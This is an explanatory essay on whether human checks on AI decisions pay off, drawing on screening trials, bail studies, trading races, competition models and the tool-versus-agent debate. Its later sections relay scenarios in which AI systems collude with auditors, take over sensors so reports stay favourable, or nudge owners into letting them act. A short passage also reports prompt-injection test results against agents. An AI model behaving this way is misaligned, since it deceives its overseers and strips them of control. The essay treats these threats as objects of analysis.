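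Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. The participants were members of the public, and the questions included graduate-level science, so specialists might well catch more of its mistakes. Still, the AI in this experiment couldn't find most of its own doubtful cases, as the last column of the shop's table assumed software could.

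### Fewer radiologists, more cancers found

In Swedish breast-cancer screening, dividing the work between radiologists and an AI system succeeded. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the other kind, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and helped them detect cancers.

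In a screening trial, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer, so the extra detection did not come from more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be chance, but the trial was large enough to make a substantial increase in these cancers unlikely. Sánchez reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% drop in the radiologists' reading workload.

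The trial is good evidence that a hospital can drop many second readings without losing accuracy. It can't show whether the remaining radiologist is needed, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. A different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, for every 100 cancers found by two radiologists, one radiologist with AI found 104 and AI alone found 98. By ScreenTrustCAD's standard, neither was worse than two radiologists.

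The break-even rule can be used to estimate roughly what that remaining check is worth. Two radiologists in the Swedish trial found about five cancers per 1,000 women. If the gap between 104 and 98 is real, and it may not be, the human reader adds about 0.3 cancers per 1,000, or one for every 3,300 scans. Many health services would probably pay for that, but they would also need to know how the radiologist changed the number of false alarms.

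### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Participants in most experiments check a machine for about an hour, whereas bail judges do it for years. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judges overruled it in 18% of cases. The judges were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime.

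A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could estimate this from the results of lenient judges.

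On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. They overruled the algorithm no less often than the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to irrelevant events, detaining more low-risk defendants after learning that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

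A rule that discourages all overrides, like Amazon's, would stop the good ones along with the bad. If the city could identify the best judges from their records, it would do better to let them overrule the algorithm and hold the others to its advice. Experience would not help identify them, since the two groups had similar amounts.

Removing the human check works only if the algorithm is good. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on age and criminal record. In about half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw its recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would have made the decisions worse, mainly by imposing bail on people who would have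 stayed out of trouble without it, so the human check was worth keeping. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds mixed results on whether judges or algorithms predict better.

### Assisted chess

These studies compare people with one machine at one time. Chess shows what can happen to the human role as the machine improves. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, gives a short history of "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From the late 1990s, the program did most of the playing, and people, some far below grandmaster level, added a good deal by choosing among its suggested moves.

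By around 2007, according to the essay, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes that the other side's program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. As a program improves, it leaves fewer errors for the player to correct, but the player is still just as likely to misclick. Similarly, the buyer's corrections in the table fell by more than half, while the number of spoiled orders stayed about the same.

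In chess, people moved to preparing the program's openings, which they could do before play began and without time pressure. A firm might similarly take its buyers off individual orders and have them look for conditions that the software handles badly. Chess is unusually favourable to machines, though, because both player and program see the whole board, so a human player has no equivalent of the skilled judge's extra information.

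### How a check gets worse

The shop's buyer caught 60% of mistakes with either model. In practice, the catch rate can fall because the machine is usually right. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

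The effect may be a different size in hospitals, because a real screening system would be wrong much less often and no patient's health depended on the answers in the study. A smaller study of ten British readers found an effect in the same direction. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so a missing warning misled them much as a wrong one would. In another experiment, bad advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert.

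Judges seem less prone to relying too heavily on algorithms, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that they do. But Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. So a judge who agrees with the algorithm has not necessarily confirmed its advice independently.

People may also lose the skill itself. In another study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. Differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop, and nobody has yet shown that it lasts. But people could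 get less practice at spotting mistakes as models make fewer of them. A buyer who reads 40 orders a day sees two mistakes a day if 5% are wrong, but only about one every five weeks if 0.1% are.

When a reviewer loses skill, removing a check that was once worthwhile can look sensible. Suppose the shop's software still gets 50 orders in 1,000 wrong, but the buyer has grown used to approving them and now catches only 30% of the mistakes. The corrections save $3,000 a month instead of $6,000, and the check loses $900. A manager who looks only at the latest figures will drop the check, although it would gain the shop $2,100 a month if the buyer were back in practice. The shop should first ask whether it could restore the buyer's skill for less than $2,100 a month. It has a further reason to restore that skill if it expects the buyer to take over when the software fails.

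### When a check is worth keeping

The example of the skilled judges suggests looking first for people who have information the model lacks. A buyer who talks to suppliers may hear of a problem weeks before it appears in the data, while one who sees only what is in the data probably has little to add. Firms can test this by recording the outcome of each person's overrides. The test is easier for orders than for bail, because a shop can let the software's original order go through in a random sample of cases and compare the results.

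Such records would also help the people doing the checking. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, and participants learned whether they had been right in only 10 of the 74 studies. Where people received explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. Where people received both, the combination did better by 0.3, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. But feedback is easy to provide where outcomes arrive quickly, as when a buyer learns within weeks whether an order sold.

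Another approach is to ask for the person's answer before showing them the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. Answering first keeps a wrong suggestion from influencing people, but it loses most of the time that automation would save, since they must do the whole task themselves. It therefore suits high-stakes decisions, such as cancer diagnoses, better than routine ones, such as orders for household goods.

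Human checks also work better when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI has helped doctors find tumours and adenomas but not diagnose complicated written cases. A doctor can inspect a marked area of a scan in seconds, but judging a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

Where no law requires a person to stay involved, a firm can apply the break-even rule, but most of these studies count every mistake equally. The check that lost $1,560 a month would pay for itself if it also prevented one mistake a year costing more than about $19,000, such as a misplaced decimal point in a very large order. A few months of records would probably contain no such mistake, so a firm that relied on them could easily drop the check too soon.

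## Whether competition forces the human steps out

A firm may be right to keep its human check and still have a rival that drops its own. The fourth premise is that the rival then gains on it. The shop in the earlier example pays $2,000 a month for a buyer to read its orders, which go out later than those of a shop that sends them unread. By Amdahl's law, the check also accounts for more of the gap in speed between the two shops as their software gets faster.

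"Competition" can mean several pressures. The mildest is copying, where a firm that has lost no customers sees another save money and does the same. Copying spreads only practices that look profitable to other firms. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

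A firm can also lose business to a faster or cheaper rival, even if its managers still believe their checks are worthwhile. Sometimes a powerful buyer or a commander demands a speed that no person can match, and the people who did the checking have no say in whether it was worth doing. A brand that has to deal with Amazon's promotions software, for example, has a reason to automate its own side. An officer who expects enemy weapons to react within seconds may require friendly ones to do the same.

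### The game of dropping checks

Suppose two firms each earn 50 while both check their software's decisions. A firm that drops its checks saves 5 in wages but loses 15 through errors. It also works faster, which wins it 20 in business from a rival that still checks. The table shows what one firm earns, depending on what both do.

| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
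| Firm keeps its checks | 50 | 30 |
| Firm drops its checks | 60 | 40 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 10 more by dropping its checks. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their checks and each earns 40 instead of 50. Neither takes business from the other, because they are equally fast again, but both now pay for the errors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, let m be the wages saved, e the cost of the extra errors to the firm, and b the business that a faster firm takes from a slower one. Dropping the checks pays for each firm if b + m is greater than e, and leaves both worse off if e is greater than m. The firms are therefore in this trap only if

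m < e < m + b.

In the example, 15 lies between 5 and 25. Several changes would take the firms out of the trap:

- If speed does not decide who wins the business, b is zero. Each firm then compares wages with errors, as in the break-even rule, and keeps its checks.
- If customers can see the errors, they may leave the careless firm. If it lost 10 of business where it used to gain 20, dropping the checks would leave it with 30.
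- If more of the losses fall on the firm itself, so that e rises from 15 to 30, dropping the checks earns it 45 against a careful rival, and it does better to stay at 50.

The last of these can also have the opposite effect. If customers bear most of the cost of errors and cannot tell which firm caused them, e might be only 3. Each firm then gains by dropping its checks, even when the other does too, so the firms face no dilemma. When both drop their checks, each earns 52.

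Firms that compete repeatedly can also avoid being forced to drop their human checks. Compared with both firms keeping their checks, a firm that drops them gains 10 per period until its rival follows, then loses 10 in every later period. If the rival would follow after one period and never go back, keeping the checks is worthwhile as long as the chance of the contest lasting another period is at least one half. Firms will find it harder to sustain this restraint when there are many rivals, or when outsiders can't see whether a firm still checks its software's work.

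### Races measured in millionths of a second

Financial markets are the clearest case of speed deciding who wins. People on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions into the early 2000s, but trading in the major markets is now almost entirely electronic. A trading firm might be offering to sell a share for £10.00 when a price change in another market makes it worth £10.01. Rivals then race to buy at the old price before the firm can cancel its offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the whole penny difference goes to whoever's message arrives first.

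Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races, because a failed order changes nothing. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the failures. For the 100 largest companies, they found:

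- An average share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
- In the most common race, the winner beat the first loser by between 5 and 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).
- Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Counting messages up to three thousandths of a second apart as part of one race raised this to 44%.

A person needs roughly 200,000 microseconds to react to a signal, so no firm in these races could have someone approve each order. Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but the economists estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

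The London data begin after machines had taken over, so they are better evidence of why human traders could not return to the races than of why those traders left. Electronic trading also made it cheaper to buy and sell shares, which would have been a reason to adopt it even without the races. People at the firms still choose the strategies and set the limits, although the races are too fast for them to take part in directly.

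The value of a microsecond also depends on the exchange's rules. In frequent batch auctions, an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together, so arriving slightly earlier usually brings no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races this way would cut the cost of liquidity, a measure of investors' trading costs, by 17%. Batch auctions would reduce b in the game. If the interval were a fraction of a second, people would still be too slow to approve each trade, but firms would have much less reason to remove automatic safety checks that take a few microseconds.

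### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A fast automated system can lose a lot of money before anyone stops it, as happened at the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Its system was processing 212 small customer orders when a fault made it send millions of orders into the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, later sanctioned the firm. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes how the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

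By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, according to the SEC. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Speed was only part of the problem. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms. Forty-five minutes is also long enough for a person to switch something off if they know what is wrong and have the authority. The case supports clear alarms and a quick way to stop the system more than it supports human approval of each trade, which would have been impossible at that pace.

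Knight bore this loss itself, and the game suggests that a firm in that position should keep its safeguards, provided it foresees the loss. If poor safeguards carry a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $460 million failure, they cost $460,000 a year on average. A firm that saves $300,000 a year by neglecting them is making a mistake, yet it will probably look more profitable than its careful rivals for decades, and firms that copy the most profitable firm will neglect their safeguards too.

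### When the person's mistakes help the customer

In the game, both firms may lose when they remove people from their decisions. In one case from a pricing experiment, both firms gained and their customers lost.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants act as competing firms. In each market, two firms each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices matched, and would pay no more than 4. Participants played five games, each against a new opponent, and every round had a 95% chance of being followed by another.

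One group set all its own prices, a second could hand over pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third could take the algorithm's recommendations but override any of them. The algorithm had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms. It starts at 4, and charges 4 again after any round in which both firms charged 4 or both charged 1. After any other round it charges 1, which penalises a rival for undercutting it. Two firms using the algorithm therefore charge 4 in every round.

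Each firm earned 120 a round when both delegated fully, but only about 69 when both took recommendations that they could override. Participants who rejected a recommended price of 4 chose prices about 2.2 lower on average. The algorithm then recommended 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, but participants often charged more, which prolonged the low recommendations.

Customers together paid 240 a round when both firms delegated fully, and about 137 when people could override the algorithm. Removing the person raised profits here because the overrides had been disrupting an arrangement that was bad for customers. A manager looking at these profits would count the overrides as costly errors and have good reason to stop them.

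Making such an algorithm available does not necessarily raise prices. By the fifth game, prices averaged 3.1 in the group without an algorithm, 2.7 in the group that could delegate fully and 2.2 in the group that received recommendations. Many participants who kept control repeatedly undercut a rival's algorithm. Undercutting could earn them 180 in one round and 30 in the next, a total of 210, while matching the algorithm's price of 4 would have earned them 240 over the two rounds. Normann and colleagues think that these participants cared more about beating their opponent than about the money.

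The experiment also casts some doubt on whether delegation would spread through copying. Full delegation earned more on average whatever the opponent did, with 120 compared with 95 if the opponent delegated and 57 compared with 50 if not. Yet the share of participants who chose it fell by about five percentage points with each game. Despite the higher average, 59% of those who delegated against a human in the first game earned less than the average for two humans playing each other, and they could see their opponent doing better. Real firms have more data than these participants, but they too may abandon a practice that pays on average after seeing it fail.

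### When every firm automates at once

A firm that automates also reduces its rivals' sales, because workers who lose their wages spend less, and most of what they stop spending would have gone to other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out how much extra automation this causes.

Their model has N identical firms in one industry. Each firm chooses the share of its jobs to automate, and four quantities matter:

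- s is the saving on each automated job, which is the wage w minus the cost of the AI.
- k measures how quickly automation gets harder. When a firm has automated a share α of its jobs, fitting AI to the next one costs kα.
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers replace, for example through new jobs.
- ℓ is the spending that the industry loses for each automated job, which is λ(1 − η)w.

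The firms share the market equally, so a firm that automates a job bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending. It continues until the cost of automating one more job equals what it gains, which happens at a share of (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. As long as both shares lie between 0 and 1, the excess is

(ℓ/k)(1 − 1/N).

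Suppose the daily wage is $100 and AI costs $30, so s is $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and replace 30% of lost wages, so ℓ is $35. Let k be $100. The table shows how much each firm automates and how much its daily profit per original job rises compared with no automation.

| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Rise in profit per job |
|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | $6.13 |
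| Two | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| Ten | 66.5% | $1.16 |
| Very many | 70% | Almost nothing |

With very many firms, competition doubles the amount of automation and eliminates the whole gain in profit, while workers also lose wages. Each firm is making its best choice and would choose the same share of automation even if it knew exactly what the others would do, so better foresight would not help. A promise among the firms to hold back would not help either, because each would do better by breaking it.

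The size of the effect depends heavily on λ. Few workers spend close to half their income on their own industry's products, and if the figure were 2%, ℓ would be $1.40 and the excess at most 1.4 percentage points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modelling a single industry understates the problem, because people who lose their jobs spend less on everything. That is a reason to apply the idea to a whole economy, but the model does not describe one.

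The model also covers only one period and treats all firms as identical. In its basic form, wages stay fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Allowing wages to fall, or owners to spend more, usually reduces the excess automation without eliminating it. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, ℓ would be negative and firms would automate too little. The economists consider this unlikely given what happened to workers after past layoffs. They also say that AI has not yet displaced enough people to test their prediction.

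The basic model's most important omission, for the question of human checks, is quality. In the model, an automated job produces exactly what a person would have produced, so there are no errors for anyone to catch. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, assume instead that firms with human specialists do better work and keep more of each dollar they earn. But the specialists' salaries are a fixed cost, while a firm pays for AI only as it uses it.

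Suppose a design studio keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales, before paying its team, if it has a full team, and 60 cents if it automates half the team's work. The full team costs $200,000 a year and the smaller one $100,000, so the full team is more profitable if sales exceed $500,000. If every local firm keeps its staff, the staff's spending might support sales of $600,000 for each studio, and a studio with a full team would earn $280,000. If every firm automates, sales might fall to $400,000, and a studio with the smaller team would earn $140,000. A studio that rebuilt its full team while the other firms stayed automated would earn $120,000.

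Both situations can last, because in each a studio does best by doing what the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a firm gains by dropping its people even if all its rivals keep theirs. Competition can preserve human work if that work earns enough extra and firms expect one another to keep their staff. Banerjee and Wang find that firms are again trapped under constant pressure to automate when local wages and local sales are too weakly linked.

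### The production web

These models describe one decision at a time. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines what happens if firms keep making that decision. In his story, companies adopt software that advises managers and then replaces most of them. Companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate and trade fastest, and increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

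People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to show a court or regulator that anything is wrong. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing something else, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive.

Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In a third, banks and regulators adapt for a while, but countries with loose rules boom and stricter countries relax their own rules to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition removes whichever slow step is left. Critch concludes that correcting one company or one AI system may achieve little if the competitive pressure on all of them remains.

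The same post describes a scenario in which two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically. One malfunctions and starts a catastrophic war. In a variant, both countries keep a human step but instruct the people involved to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Those people have no room to use their own judgment, and the war happens anyway.

These stories assume a lot if they are read as forecasts. A reader who admired Critch's post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may push back. In the game's terms, Critch assumes that b is large in almost every industry. It is large in high-frequency trading, but a supermarket wins few customers by reordering toilet brushes an hour sooner than its rival.

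### Judging by results

Another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, wrote a related story in 2021 that depends less on companies racing each other. He presented it as a case where making AI do what people want proves harder than he expected, not as his main forecast.

In this story, AI systems design factories, robots and investments, and people soon cannot evaluate them or say why one factory design is better than another. They can still see whether the products sell, whether the investors get paid and whether a city survives a simulated attack, so they start judging the systems by these results. When a system cheats, for example by colluding with an auditor, people add more cameras and audits and impose larger penalties. These repairs work, and each one makes it seem safer to hand over more decisions.

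Competition could combine with the other premises in the following way. Once people cannot evaluate a plan, asking them to approve it adds delay and catches almost nothing, so under the break-even rule the approval step should be removed. People are then left with measuring results, which machines can also do faster. Worried countries continue because they expect to become militarily irrelevant if they stop alone. Eventually, the systems take control of the cameras and sensors to keep the reports favourable, and no one can tell from the reports that this has happened.

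This arrangement has the same weak point as the radiotherapy example, where a model's accuracy score improved even though using the model caused more deaths.

### Would well-aligned firms still serve their owners?

Christiano disagreed with Critch, arguing that competition alone would not leave a company's shareholders with nothing. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, trade quickly and reinvest heavily. It could match its rivals at every step and still give the proceeds to its owners, or spend them on food and clean water if those ran short. If the shareholders did end up with nothing, Christiano argued, the problem to fix would be that their AI systems were not doing what they wanted.

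Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to make a company uncompetitive. Suppose that most companies reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on its owners, and that growth is proportional to reinvestment. By the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, that company will have grown about 6,900-fold, so it falls behind very slowly.

Critch replied that the loss of control would come earlier, through steps that each board approves. In his example, an automated chief executive at first consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this. Christiano considers a system plainly misaligned if it keeps its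 board content while drifting away from what the board wants, whatever pressure led to it.

Part of the disagreement is over how much time and work a consultation takes. If a board can check in a few days whether its system is still serving it, the company loses little by continuing to check, and b is small. If a proper check takes months of expert work, a company that skips it gains a real lead. Better methods of inspecting AI systems would therefore weaken the competitive pressure as well as catch more faults. Without them, a board that relies on results alone can't be sure which of the two situations it is in.

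## The argument that tools become agents

A company worried about losing control of its AI could use it only as an adviser. The software would work out the best price or factory design, and people would decide whether to follow its advice. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 and 2012 that even extremely capable AI could work this way. Critics replied that such a system wouldn't remain an adviser for long, because its owners would gain by letting it act.

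### One different instruction

The proposal was part of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's (2012) critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky objected that the institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. The only difference is that a tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out.

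Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or take another road. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick the driver, since it has no goal that doing so would advance.

Karnofsky had written out a simple version of the program a year earlier, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program goes through every possible action, predicts and scores the outcome, and reports the action with the best score. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a "master function", a loop that uses the predictions to pursue a goal directly. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered. His doubt was that a program that could only send data over the internet might achieve less than a well-funded person.

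The change from tool to agent is therefore technically small. Karnofsky argued that a programmer can keep the calculation and leave out the power to act, because the two are separate steps. For the same reason, a programmer can add that power back. A spreadsheet that displays the gift shop's order of seven ornaments needs only one more instruction to email that order to the supplier.

Turning a tool into an agent is a much larger change when the action is physical. Karnofsky told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. A self-driving car needs sensors, controls and a way of coping with pedestrians, and a route planner has none of these. Tools turn into agents most easily in jobs that people do entirely on a computer, such as trading shares, ordering stock or editing code.

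Tallinn also suggested that rival groups would face pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed, but thought the first group to switch on such a system would probably win before a race could develop. In 2012 he added that anyone who let a powerful AI act before being very sure of it would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of short-sighted greed.

He did accept that people might gradually let a tool collect more data by itself, as they stopped reviewing steps that had proved reliable. Google later automated the cooling of its data centres in much the same way, and nobody there had to be reckless or greedy to take the next step.

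### Results instead of advice

The essayist Gwern replied to Karnofsky with two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One is that agents are worth more to their users. Gwern points out that investors want to make money, and even excellent advice on which share to buy for the next few microseconds is only a means to that. Similarly, drivers want directions only so that they can arrive. A tool leaves its user to act on its output, and sometimes the user can't do that in time.

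An organisation can also run short of people to oversee its automated systems. Gwern notes that the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. An air force in that position has to fly fewer drones or have each pilot check less.

YouTube, another of Gwern's examples, supports a slightly different point. It gained by training its software on results, while users still decided whether to watch what it recommended. The site used to recommend videos by predicting what each user would watch next. It then adopted a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that led to good results more likely. The new system could account for how a recommendation affected later viewing, which the old predictions ignored. In a 2019 talk, one of its developers called it the largest improvement from a single launch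 at YouTube in two years.

Gwern claims that there will always be pressure to replace tools with agents, but not that agents will replace tools everywhere. Regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the change, and users would still prefer a tool if the agent were considerably worse.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents end up making better predictions, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a product sells at any price up to some limit between $0 and $1,000, and the shop doesn't know the limit. A program that has only records of past sales at random prices needs about 2,000 of them to narrow the limit to a range of $1. A program that can choose the prices starts at $500, and each sale or refusal halves the range, so ten trials are enough. Real customers differ, which makes the task harder for both programs, but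 choosing the trials can still save a lot of data.

A program can similarly choose which existing data to learn from. If it is learning to tell cats from dogs and has 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, it will learn more from a second cat than from a hundredth dog. It can also choose to spend more computing time on the hard parts of a problem and less on the easy ones.

People can sometimes get these advantages while still approving each decision. The shop's owner could approve all ten trial prices in ten minutes and keep almost all the benefit. Karnofsky had similarly argued that a tool could recommend what data to collect and explain why. Approval becomes impractical when a program must make thousands or millions of choices to learn.

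The Go-playing program AlphaGo needed to make that many decisions. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, which brought it to professional level, and then became better than any human by playing against itself. Nobody could have approved every move in those practice games, but nobody needed to, because a bad move in practice does no harm. Once it had learned, its owners no longer had to let it act freely. The program could have displayed its preferred move and left the choice to a human player.

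Gwern uses "agency" broadly enough to include attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input. But a translation program that uses attention still only displays a translation. The argument about learning therefore gives developers a good reason to build tools with agent-like methods. It doesn't give users a reason to let those tools act unless the tools must learn from experience in the real world, as when a shop wants to know how its customers respond to prices.

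Reinforcement learning helped change Karnofsky's mind about tools. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, recalls having thought that the difference between tools and agents might explain why experts seemed unconcerned about the dangers of AI. After getting to know the field better, he concluded that no group of experts had a strong answer to those dangers. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he adds that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also come to doubt that people could see how a powerful program reached its answers. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would be infeasible.

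### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because displaying an answer is one of its possible actions. It can match the tool by declining to act when acting is unhelpful, and can do better when acting helps. As with the optimiser that controlled both price and stock, the proof compares the best choices available, which a real program may not find.

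Suppose software drafts 100 orders and gets five wrong. A buyer can check an order for $2 and, to keep the example simple, catches every mistake. A wrong order that goes out costs $200. The software could show the buyer every order, as a tool would, or send some without review.

| How the shop uses the software | Orders the buyer checks | Wrong orders sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shows every order | 100 | 0 | $200 |
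| It shows only the five wrong orders | 5 | 0 | $10 |
| It shows only four of the wrong orders | 4 | 1 | $208 |
| It sends every order | 0 | 5 | $1,000 |

An agent that could pick out all five of its mistakes would save the shop $190, but one that picked out only four would do slightly worse than a tool. The software could match the tool by showing every order, but it or its owner would first have to estimate correctly how well it recognised its mistakes. In the experiment described earlier, GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

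In Gwern's version of this condition, the agent needs enough data to learn where it should stop acting, and enough time afterwards for the benefits of those lessons to outweigh the losses from learning them. A shop can meet both requirements for routine orders, but nobody can meet them for a disaster that happens once in ten years, because the agent would have to learn from the disaster itself.

The proof also relies on the assumption that the power to act does no harm when the agent doesn't use it. A bad suggestion wastes a minute if a person only reads it, but may do lasting damage if an agent carries it out. The power to act also attracts attackers. In an attack that security researchers call *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page. A tool that reads the page might display something false, but an agent might send the attacker its user's passwords.

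Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from Trajectory Labs, which the company commissioned to test this danger. The testers tried 72 such attacks ten times each on several AI agents. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded when nothing checked its actions, and about 6% succeeded when an automatic reviewer did. Anthropic's own models resisted all 720 attempts with a similar check, and almost all of them without it. An agent can therefore be well defended, but its owner has to provide defences that a tool without the power to act would not need.

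### When the best plan is to let the tool act

In Gwern's argument, people choose to turn the tool into an agent. Stuart Armstrong suggested in *Tools want to become agents* that the tool itself might recommend this. He imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the AI, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to make the AI an agent that pursues it, and that plan looks better the more capable the AI is.

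Armstrong adds that this need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect. It might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would let the tool act through them.

Several readers objected. One argued that a tool does nothing by default, so if a person told it to make a million paperclips and stop, it would be disobeying by creating an agent that kept making them. Armstrong replied that the tool could suggest turning itself into an agent and then stop, as instructed. Another reader thought a tool could propose this only if it could reason about changing itself. Google Maps can't propose that anyone let it drive, because it only compares routes.

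Armstrong's argument therefore applies only to a planner that already has much of what people fear in an agent. The planner must search among plans of every kind, including plans for its own future use. To hide part of a plan, it would also need a preference about what happens after it answers, which Karnofsky's tool lacks. Armstrong said he could construct a simple case in which a tool's best plan was to become an agent, but that the real question was how far the case would generalise.

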